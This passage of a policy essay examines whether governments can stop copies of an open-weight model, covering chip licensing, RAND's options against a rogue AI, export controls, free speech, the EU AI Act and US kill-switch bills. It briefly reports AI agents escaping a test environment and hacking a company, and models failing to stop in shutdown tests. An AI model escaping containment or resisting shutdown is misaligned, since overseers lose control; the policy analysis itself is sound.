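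The defence ministry's closed network can't send requests to Larkfield. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing, which could cover such a case. The chip counts its operations and stops or slows down when it has used up its allowance. The next licence can arrive on a physical medium. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would use up an allowance of 10^21 in just under 12 days of continuous work. The paper cites a commercial precedent, Intel's "On Demand" programme, in which customers unlock features of server processors remotely. The ministry would still have to agree to depend on Larkfield, and a military customer might well refuse.

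None of this works on weights that Larkfield has already published unencrypted. The scheme stops a copy by withholding a key, and an unencrypted file doesn't need one. Ordinary chips also run calculations without checking for permission. If Larkfield publishes Heron unencrypted in March and switches to encrypted releases in June, it can revoke the June copies, but the March copies will keep running. An expiry date in the March file would have no effect unless the holder's software acted on it.

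Governments could require every new chip to block Heron. A block based on fingerprints would catch exact copies but miss Egret, because fine-tuning changed its weights. A chip that runs only approved models would stop Egret too, but every student, hospital and company would then need approval for every model they trained or modified. A developer that wants to be able to revoke a model therefore has to decide this before the first release and give up some of the freedom to inspect and adapt the weights that makes open release valuable.

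### Switching off the chips

An authority could also license the chip, whatever model it runs. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. The blocks stop the chip from working unless it has a current licence. The authority would have to know which chips to disable, but it wouldn't need to recognise the model. The measure would therefore work on Egret and on Wren, the distilled student that no comparison of weights can link to Heron. It would also stop weather forecasts, medical research and anything else running on the same chip.

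Chips people already own wouldn't have the off-switch. Petrie warns that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing older AI chips takes even longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore classes enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical. Suppose the design takes three years, the total number of chips stays constant, and data centres then replace a fifth of them each year. Five years from now, 40 percent of the chips would have the switch. If the number of chips instead doubled every year, and all the new ones had the switch, the share would reach 75 percent in the same time. In either case, the remaining old chips could still run Heron.

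A licensing authority that could stop a dangerous model could also threaten to switch off another country's computers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests sharing the power among governments. If five governments share it and a chip needs a licence from only one of them, the chip stops only when all five refuse. If it needs licences from all five, any one of them can stop it, and if it needs a majority, three must refuse. Requiring more refusals makes a shutdown harder to abuse but also harder to carry out in an emergency, and I don't expect governments to agree quickly on how many to require.

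### Emergency measures on whole networks

If nobody knows which machines are running a dangerous model, a government could try to disable machines or connections everywhere. Vermeer (2025) examined three ways of doing this in a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed that an AI outside human control was spreading around the world and threatening a catastrophe, and he considered only measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

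The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, nobody could predict how many computers would fail. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside it to a tenth, and large data centres may be as well shielded. The pulses would probably damage the power grid badly, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the option may not be viable, and that authorities who know where the AI is running would do better to cut the power to that data centre or region.

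The second option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer considers in three forms:

| Target | What it would take | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the US | Routes through smaller and private networks |
| The domain name system, which turns website names into numeric addresses | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them based in the US | Connections that use numeric addresses, and for about a day most name lookups |
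| Exchange points and undersea cables | Disconnecting more than 1,000 exchanges and several hundred cables | Satellite, domestic and private connections |

Disabling only the 10 to 20 biggest internet exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial equipment also depend on the internet, so any effective internet shutdown would do enormous damage. Vermeer points out that a shutdown would only contain the AI, and that people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

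Shutting down the internet would be an especially poor way to stop Heron. A copy on a student's laptop doesn't need a connection. Copies at hosting companies would keep running, though customers couldn't reach them, and Larkfield's own stop command might not get through either. The only copies that would stop within a day are those that need a new permission every 24 hours, and Larkfield could already revoke those.

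Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would look for its copies and delete them. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. A hunter capable enough to beat the rogue AI might also be hard to control. If it were used against Heron, it would have to break into the computers of thousands of people who had downloaded the model legally.

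Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan a joint response before they need one. His scenario is harder than an ordinary recall in one way, since Heron isn't trying to spread or defend itself and many of its holders would stop it if given a good reason. But that also makes the collateral damage from such tools much harder to justify.

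### Where export controls still work

Export controls let a government require a licence before goods, software or technical information go to foreigners. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if they are applied at the right chokepoints, and only there. Chokepoints are places where a government can block something users need.

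In June, customers could use Fable 5 only through Anthropic's servers, so access could be blocked there. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the legal basis as unsettled, because it isn't clear that a company exports anything when someone abroad sends its model a question and gets an answer.

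Published weights have no equivalent chokepoint. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but excluded open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. An essay in Just Security links the exclusion partly to the kind of backlash that SB 1047 had provoked, and argues that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective". International rules offer little help either, as SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, considers it open to interpretation whether multilateral export standards apply to AI models.

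Controlling chips is a more promising approach, because every running copy needs hardware and few companies make the most powerful AI chips. A US rule issued in November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia and Iran to identify their end users, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. The rule mainly aims to keep Chinese companies from training their best models on American chips. The duty to identify users is the most useful part for shutdown, because an order to cut off a user has to identify them. But knowing who a customer is doesn't show which model they run, and chips already delivered keep working, so chip controls mostly limit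 how many copies people can run later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also prefers controls on chips to a ban on open models. SiliconANGLE reports that he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wanted limits on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models. Anthropic competes with companies that release open-weight models, so it would benefit from some of these measures.

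Sanctions on a developer are less useful for stopping copies. In July 2026, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, and that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Either step would at most reduce the number of future releases.

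A government could also apply export controls to a model's output. According to another essay in Just Security, leading models can probably generate technical information that export law already controls, such as details of weapons. A host that sent such answers abroad might break the law even if anyone could download the model. But lawmakers wrote those controls for fixed information passing between known parties, and nobody can list in advance everything a model might write.

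### Free-speech limits

In the United States, an order to stop publishing weights may conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published.

The closest precedent for restricting the release of weights concerns encryption. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, release the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle or a paper about it. He sued, and a district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An essay in Lawfare that recounts the case opposes a general right to distribute weights, because programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, whereas nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers.

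A second Lawfare essay argues that if legislators restrict weights because they enable dangerous capabilities, the law regulates what the weights do rather than what they express, and that courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code. A Lawfare essay on the other side of the debate stresses that language models are trained on speech and that their weights reflect its statistical patterns. The first view seems stronger when weights are considered as a file, though a developer could reply that fine-tuning a model to give particular answers is a form of expression.

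Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, because courts could strike down a licensing law that lacked these protections just when the government needed it. The protections might resemble those the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly, and bear the burden of proving that the film was not protected speech.

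A takedown order for Heron could probably meet similar conditions if a judge reviewed it within days. The government would find it harder to explain what the order would achieve once 40,000 people had the file. Orders to end processes or cut power raise a weaker free-speech objection because they restrict the use of a machine but leave people free to publish. Such orders could still raise free-speech concerns if the government targeted a model because it disliked the model's answers.

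### Whether stopping the large hosts would be enough

Some of these difficulties would matter less if only a few companies could run a capable model. A government could then order those companies to stop it and ignore the downloads on everyone else's disks. How well this works depends largely on how much memory the model needs. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026), while Qwen 3.8 27B has about 27 billion. Multiplying the number of weights by the space each one takes gives the minimum memory:

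| Model | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |

A running copy also needs some memory for the text it is working on. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 would need at least 70 H100s at 16 bits per weight, or at least 18 at 4 bits. Few individuals own that much hardware. Qwen would fit on one H100 at 16 bits per weight, or on a good gaming graphics card at 4 bits.

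Concentrating on hosts is a fairly good approach for the largest models. Compression doesn't change this much, since even at 4 bits Kimi K3 is far too big for a laptop. But a university or a medium-sized company can own 18 chips without being a large host, and foreign hosts can ignore an American order. Governments can publish models too. Two days after the June order, Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Lawfare essay that described Z.ai's release. Unless China and probably several other countries cooperated, orders to hosts would leave many copies of a popular Chinese model running.

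The argument fails for small models, because anyone with a suitable computer can host them. This may be tolerable for now, since small models are usually less capable. But Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model, failed to stop more often than any other model in the ShutdownMod tests, so the copies that are hardest for outsiders to reach may also be among the least likely to stop when their operators ask.

How much the remaining copies matter depends on the kind of harm Heron could cause. If it gives bad medical advice, stopping 90 percent of its use will prevent roughly 90 percent of the harm. If it could help one person make a biological weapon, a single remaining copy might be enough, and someone who intended to make a weapon would have a strong reason to keep a copy.

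## How laws and bills since SB 1047 set the limit

A government needs legal authority to stop copies of a model that it doesn't run, and few of the laws passed since SB 1047 would help. California, New York and Illinois have settled for requiring disclosure. The European Union can demand that a developer recall a model, and a bill in the US Congress would require a kill switch. The laws and the bill differ in who has a duty, which copies of Heron it covers, whether it extends to a modified model like Egret, and how much of it still applies after Larkfield has published the weights.

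### The European Union's recall power

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for models and for systems. Heron is a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many tasks. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot that uses Heron. Article 93 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that a model's provider restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and put it on the European market. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers since August 2, 2026.

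The legal bar for a recall is fairly low. Under Article 93, the Commission can request one if doing so is "necessary and appropriate". To demand new safety measures, it needs a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action.

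Article 3 defines a recall as any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. It defines a withdrawal as any measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. For Heron, getting a hospital to switch off its copy would be a recall, and taking down the download page would be a withdrawal.

Both definitions cover an "AI system", while Article 93 concerns a "model". According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. Larkfield's lawyers could therefore argue that the Act doesn't define what recalling a model means. They would probably lose, because EU courts avoid readings that leave a provision with no effect, and the sensible fix is to read "system" as "model" in both definitions.

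That fix doesn't help with the word "deployers". The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A student who runs Egret at home for fun isn't a deployer, so on a literal reading a recall doesn't have to cover the student's copy.

The word "aims" matters more, because it means the European definition doesn't require success. SB 1047 would have required a shutdown that worked, but only for copies the developer controlled. The European definition also covers copies outside the developer's control. If Larkfield takes down its page, writes to every customer it knows and publishes a warning, it has taken measures that aim to disable Heron, even if 39,000 of the 40,000 downloaders keep using it. A developer of open weights can comply with such a rule, which is presumably why product law is worded this way. But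 a regulator who hears that "the recall is complete" can't tell from that how many copies have stopped.

Article 93 also applies only to the model's provider. To reach hosts and users, authorities would have to treat their products as systems. When a system presents a risk, the authorities of an EU country can order any operator, including distributors and deployers, to withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. A German authority could use this power against a hospital that runs Egret, without involving Larkfield.

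The Act also has something like a shutdown duty, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The button is for the user's staff, so it doesn't depend on the provider having a connection to the copy. SB 1047 would instead have given the switch to the developer. The Act's stop button doesn't help if the user wants to keep the system running. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

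### What open release changes under the AI Act

Publishing Heron would relieve Larkfield of few duties under the Act. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and information on its use, doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Heron, at 10^26 or more, is at least ten times that threshold. Larkfield would have to test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though theft protection would achieve little once anyone can download it.

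Nor does the exemption remove the recall power. Article 93 has no exception for open-weight models, large or small.

A broader exemption covers open-source systems. The Act does not apply to them unless they are high-risk, belong to a prohibited category or have to carry labels, as chatbots and image generators do. Many hobby projects will qualify for the exemption.

The Act doesn't define a derivative. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, so the threshold scales with the original model. It is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26, close to SB 1047's fixed figure of 3 × 10^25, and about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model trained with 10^25. A modifier who can't find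 out the original figure uses a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10^23, the amount of training compute above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose.

Egret's maker is far below all of these thresholds, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifiers would come close. So nobody is the provider of Egret as a new model. The guidelines don't settle whether Egret is legally still Heron, in which case a recall of Heron should include it and Larkfield would have to make some effort to have it stopped, or whether Larkfield never put Egret on the market and has no duty for it. Like the Californian threshold, the Commission's thresholds miss the cheap fine-tuning that can remove a model's safeguards.

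### California, New York and Illinois

In 2025, Senator Wiener introduced SB 53, a much narrower bill than SB 1047, and Governor Newsom signed it that September. It has applied since January 1, 2026, and does not require developers to be able to shut anything down.

In July 2025, the same Assembly committee that had rewritten SB 1047's definition proposed adding a weaker requirement to SB 53. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control" during a critical incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) states that this was only a disclosure requirement and that, unlike SB 1047, the bill would not make developers maintain the ability to shut a model down. A developer could have complied by disclosing that it lacked this ability. The enacted law does not require the disclosure.

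The law does require companies that develop models using more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new one. Deploying includes making a model available for copying and modification, so an open release counts. The largest developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. After release, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The July version counted any theft of weights as an incident, but the enacted version counts a theft only if it results in death or injury, so Larkfield would not have to report a theft of Heron that killed or injured no one.

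New York's RAISE Act, as amended to follow SB 53, has no shutdown duty either. Illinois has enacted a third such law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, took the same approach. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's main obligations largely mirror those in the state laws, including a requirement to publish a framework that covers the security of model weights.

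These laws never require anyone to shut down a copy, so they avoid the argument over released copies. That made them much easier to pass. It also means that if Heron turned out to be dangerous in March, none of the three laws would give a state official a way to shut it down, or even a list of who could.

### California's rule for download sites

One California law does cover published weights, though it concerns labelling. The California AI Transparency Act requires makers of popular image, video and audio generators to put hidden, machine-readable marks in the output. AB 853, a 2025 amendment, extends the Act to sites that offer a generator's weights or source code for download in California. From January 1, 2027, these sites may not knowingly make available a generator that doesn't add the required marks. There is no size threshold, so the rule applies to a university's download page as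 well as to Hugging Face. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day is a separate violation.

Heron writes text, so the law doesn't apply to it, but the law's design avoids the question of what a derivative is. If somebody takes an image generator, deletes the marking step and uploads the result, the site only needs to know that the marks are missing, not whose model it was or how much computing power went into the change. A legislature could regulate dangerous models the same way, by describing what a site may not offer, although missing marks are far easier to check for than dangerous abilities.

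The rule has two weak points. A site that never tests its uploads may never "knowingly" break it, which gives sites a reason not to test. The rule also probably covers only generators whose makers have the labelling duty themselves. When the Act took effect in August 2026, those were the generators with more than a million monthly users.

At that date, the Act also had a rule about stopping modified copies. When a company learned that a licensee had altered the company's generator so that it could no longer add the marks, the company had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the generator. The legal duty to stop a copy outside the developer's control fell on the person who had the copy. The rule works for a business with a negotiated contract, but it can't work for weights under the MIT licence, which has no termination clause, or for a licensee the company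 has never heard of. SB 1000, a bill before the legislature that August, proposed to limit the revocation duty to licensees the company can identify and to relieve companies of any need to look for others.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, said that "no law guarantees" that companies can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong.

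Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would write rules requiring certain companies to be able to stop a system from answering, cut off all its users or particular ones, and shut it down. A company needs a kill switch only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that includes one.
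- It offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

The bill can cover a company that did not train the model. A large cloud company that downloads Heron and earns $600 million from selling access would need a kill switch for its copies, even if it had never dealt with Larkfield. The bill therefore covers large hosts more directly than SB 1047, which would have reached them only through customers who rented enormous numbers of chips.

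Developers that only publish weights would have no duty. A download page might count as "something similar" to a hosted service, but few developers earn $500 million from weights they release for free.

The revenue condition can also end an existing duty. Suppose Larkfield earns $600 million from Heron in 2027 and then publishes the weights. Three cloud companies start selling access at lower prices, and in 2028 each earns $200 million from Heron while Larkfield's income falls to $400 million. Total revenue from Heron has grown to $1 billion a year, but from 2029 no company needs to be able to switch off any copy of it, including Larkfield's own.

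The bill requires companies that qualify to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", a phrase with the same ambiguity that caused trouble in California. If it means only the copies that a company operates, the limit is roughly the same as SB 1047's. If it includes Heron wherever it runs, Larkfield would have to be able to stop every downloaded copy, which is impossible. The first reading is much more plausible because the rest of the definition concerns companies that run services, but legislators could remove the doubt by adding the word "operated".

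The bill doesn't mention derivatives. It covers a system "developed utilizing" more than $100 million of computing power, so a host that offered Egret would have to decide whether Heron's training counts toward that amount. It probably does, because nobody could have developed Egret without it. Wren, the distilled student, is a harder case because Heron's training contributed to it only indirectly.

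The Department of Homeland Security could settle all this by rule. The bill would require it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department must consider several factors, including "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". California's legislators argued for months about released weights, but this bill would leave the question to the department without indicating whether openness should increase or reduce a company's duties.

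The department could also order a shutdown, but only after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, and a loss of control. The company would have to preserve the weights and notify operators and users as far as practicable. For an open-weight model, a public notice may be the only part of the order that reaches people who downloaded it, and they would have no duty to act on it. Refusing an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and failing to maintain the switch up to $2 million. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

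Incidents during "structured testing" don't count. The July escape prompted much of the bill's support, but OpenAI has said it began in an internal evaluation, so a company in its position might argue that the escape would not have triggered an order. The likely reply is that testing stops being structured when the agents leave the test environment and break into another company.

Lieu was thinking mainly of closed models. In an August interview reported on his office's website (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he argued for passing the bill that year because "the advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. A duty on whoever runs the service is a reasonable design for that problem, but the bill's name suggests that it does more.

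Little time remains to pass it. As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Bills that act before release

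Other federal proposals focus on the period before a model is released to the public. Of these, the FRONTIER Act addresses open weights most explicitly. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan sponsored the original bill, which went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, meaning a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. If Larkfield had sold access to Heron for a year and then wanted to release the same weights publicly, it would have to publish a new report with its risk assessments and their results, either before the release or at the same time. This rule is sensible because a model that is safe behind Larkfield's filters may not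 be safe without them. But it is weak, because the reporting section doesn't prevent Larkfield from publishing a worrying assessment and releasing the weights anyway. A false report could cost Larkfield up to $1 million a day.

The July text has no general category of derivatives. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If Larkfield fine-tunes Heron, the result is clearly a frontier model. Egret's status is less clear, because more than 10^26 operations went into its weights but its maker performed almost none of them. A court would surely hesitate to treat a student with a graphics card as a frontier developer.

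Some of Larkfield's duties would continue after release. It would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident involving Heron. The definition includes any theft of the weights, whereas SB 53 counts theft only if somebody is hurt. It also includes "unauthorized" modification. Egret would not count as unauthorized if Heron's licence allows fine-tuning. If the licence prohibits removing safeguards, as a company's own licence might, every jailbroken copy is arguably an incident that Larkfield would have to report. The duty to secure weights covers only "nonpublic" ones, so for Heron it would end on the day of release.

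The July bill would have let the Commerce Secretary issue orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and violations could cost up to $10 million a day. This would have been the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, presumably to rule out another improvised order like the one Anthropic received in June. But the order would have bound the developer, who can't carry it out on other people's machines.

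Trahan published a revised version in December without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, in the same week that two stronger bills appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

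Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose the strictest formal requirement. A developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, after independent organisations had tested it. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on outside testers but sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable when their models did unintended harm to others. Jacobs also promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).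 Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

Neither that statement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues discusses open weights. A rule about release would normally apply to them anyway, since publishing a file is the most complete kind of release. If the government approves a closed model and later regrets it, it can still use its emergency powers, but once it approves open weights, it can make no further effective decision about them. Liability raises a similar question. If Egret injures someone in a way that neither its maker nor Larkfield intended, whether it still counts as one of Larkfield's models could determine whether any company is willing to publish a capable model.

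Hashim and colleagues mainly object that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately. The delay is a particular problem for open weights because, by Raschka's measurements, the best open-weight models now match closed ones after two to six months. If the law passed tomorrow, anyone could probably download a model as capable as today's best long before the first mandatory test. Until then, the government would have only the emergency orders, its least effective tool against downloaded models.

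The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on December 4 by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys systems that could enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It would also ban the most dangerous systems. Because a ban on a type of system applies regardless of who controls the copy, it would make possession or use unlawful for downloaders too, if its wording extends to them, but it wouldn't make them easier to find.

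Senate leaders have been negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that it would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block certain releases, subject to court challenge. The negotiators had not published the bill's text.

### The texts side by side

Where a proposal's sponsors and reviewers have described it without giving a rule on modified models, the table says so.

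| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the duty | Copies covered | Modified models | After public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force, powers since August 2026 | The model's provider | All that deployers have received | Modifier becomes a provider above a third of the original computing power | Recall still possible, but the provider only has to try |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10^26 operations | No shutdown duty | A developer's own fine-tuning counts toward the threshold | Incident reports |
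| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Largely as in SB 53 | No shutdown duty | Largely as in SB 53 | Incident reports |
| California AB 853 | Site rule starts January 1, 2027 | Sites offering weights for download | Image, video and audio generators on the site | Treated like any other generator | Applies only to published models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | Companies earning $500 million from a service | Probably those the company runs | Not mentioned | Nothing for downloads, unless the department changes the definitions |
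| FRONTIER Act, July text | In committee, revised in December | Developers above 10^26 operations | Emergency orders bind the developer | A developer's own fine-tuning counts toward the threshold | New assessment at release, then incident reports |
| MONITOR Act | New in December | Developers of advanced models | Any model before release | No rule described | Approval comes before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers, with government testers | Any frontier model before internal or external use | No rule described | Emergency halting orders, liability |
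| AI Threat Prevention Act | Advocacy group's proposal | Not specified in its summary | Dangerous systems before use or deployment | No rule described | Outright ban on the most dangerous |

Only the European text allows a demand about copies that the developer doesn't control, and it can do so because the developer would only have to try to comply. None of the American texts requires a developer to stop downloads, at least on the most natural reading.

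### Whether the limit rewards release

Critics say that limiting shutdown requirements to models under a developer's control rewards the wrong behaviour. A company that keeps its model on its own servers must build and maintain a shutdown procedure and answer to regulators. A company that publishes the same model on its first day and never runs a service has no procedure to maintain, even though nobody can stop its model. Mowshowitz made this objection to SB 1047, and the revenue condition in the AI Kill Switch Act strengthens it.

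If publishing a model's weights ends only the shutdown duty, the reward is probably small. Larkfield would hardly give up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to avoid the small expense of turning off its own servers. The incentive is stronger if publishing also frees a developer from incident reports, security rules and liability, because the developer then has a reason to publish that is unrelated to the benefits of openness. Legislators can prevent this by limiting only the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls and leaving the other duties in place, as SB 1047 did with its release rules and the July FRONTIER Act does with incident reports.

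Defenders of the limit reply that a duty to shut down all copies would in effect ban releasing weights. That is true of weights in ordinary files, and it will remain true of encrypted weights at least until chips that run a model only with permission become common.

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, Washington discussed restricting open weights directly. On July 16, Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Within a week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the government could sanction Chinese laboratories that publish such models, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to make it. On July 23, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) announced a more modest response to distillation, a bill from Schiff and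 Senator Jim Banks to help companies share information about such attacks.

The AI industry mostly opposed a ban on open-weight models. Nvidia organised a letter defending them, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay saying that his company had never called for banning them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies wanted regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. Both companies stood to gain from their positions, though that doesn't make either of them wrong. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models, so it sells more chips when more copies are in use. The chip controls that Amodei preferred to a ban would mainly burden Anthropic's competitors.

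Amodei's position is narrower than a general defence of open weights, because he also wanted safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. A model might pass as a hosted service but fail as an open release, because an honest test of an open release has to assume that users will remove every safeguard they can. Fable 5's filters, for example, would not be included if someone published its weights. An open-weight developer could fairly object that, for the most capable models, applying the same testing requirement to open and closed models amounts to the ban that Amodei says he doesn't want. Supporters of testing could answer that such a ban would at least rest on evidence about a particular model.

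Others criticised Anthropic for wanting too little government power over any model, open or closed. In October *Politico* published a leaked bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but the bill didn't mention the harm of not blocking the model. Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state law.

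A slow court procedure does less harm when the model is closed, because the company can still switch it off after a judge takes three weeks to rule. A developer of an open-weight model could publish the weights while the case was pending, unless the court issued a temporary order first.

That is the best argument for putting the main duties before release, and a broad coalition now applies it to all advanced models. In a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), organisations including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote that recent incidents showed the need for "more examination of models before they are deployed", with mandatory, independent audits. Future of Life Institute (2024) had already proposed stricter rules for open weights. Developers would have to test advanced open-weight models in secure environments, and would be legally responsible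 for taking all reasonable measures against retraining for illegal purposes. Larkfield would then be accountable for models like Egret without having to control them. But tampering has easily defeated every defence that researchers have tested, so taking "all reasonable measures" may sometimes mean not releasing the model.

Duties before release work only if tests find the danger in time, and they bind only developers within the government's reach. Moonshot, for example, can publish model weights in Beijing without US approval. If American developers had to wait for permission and Chinese ones didn't, people who want open weights would use more Chinese models, over which American regulators have the least influence. Requiring tests before American companies may host or sell a model would cover foreign models too, but only at those companies.

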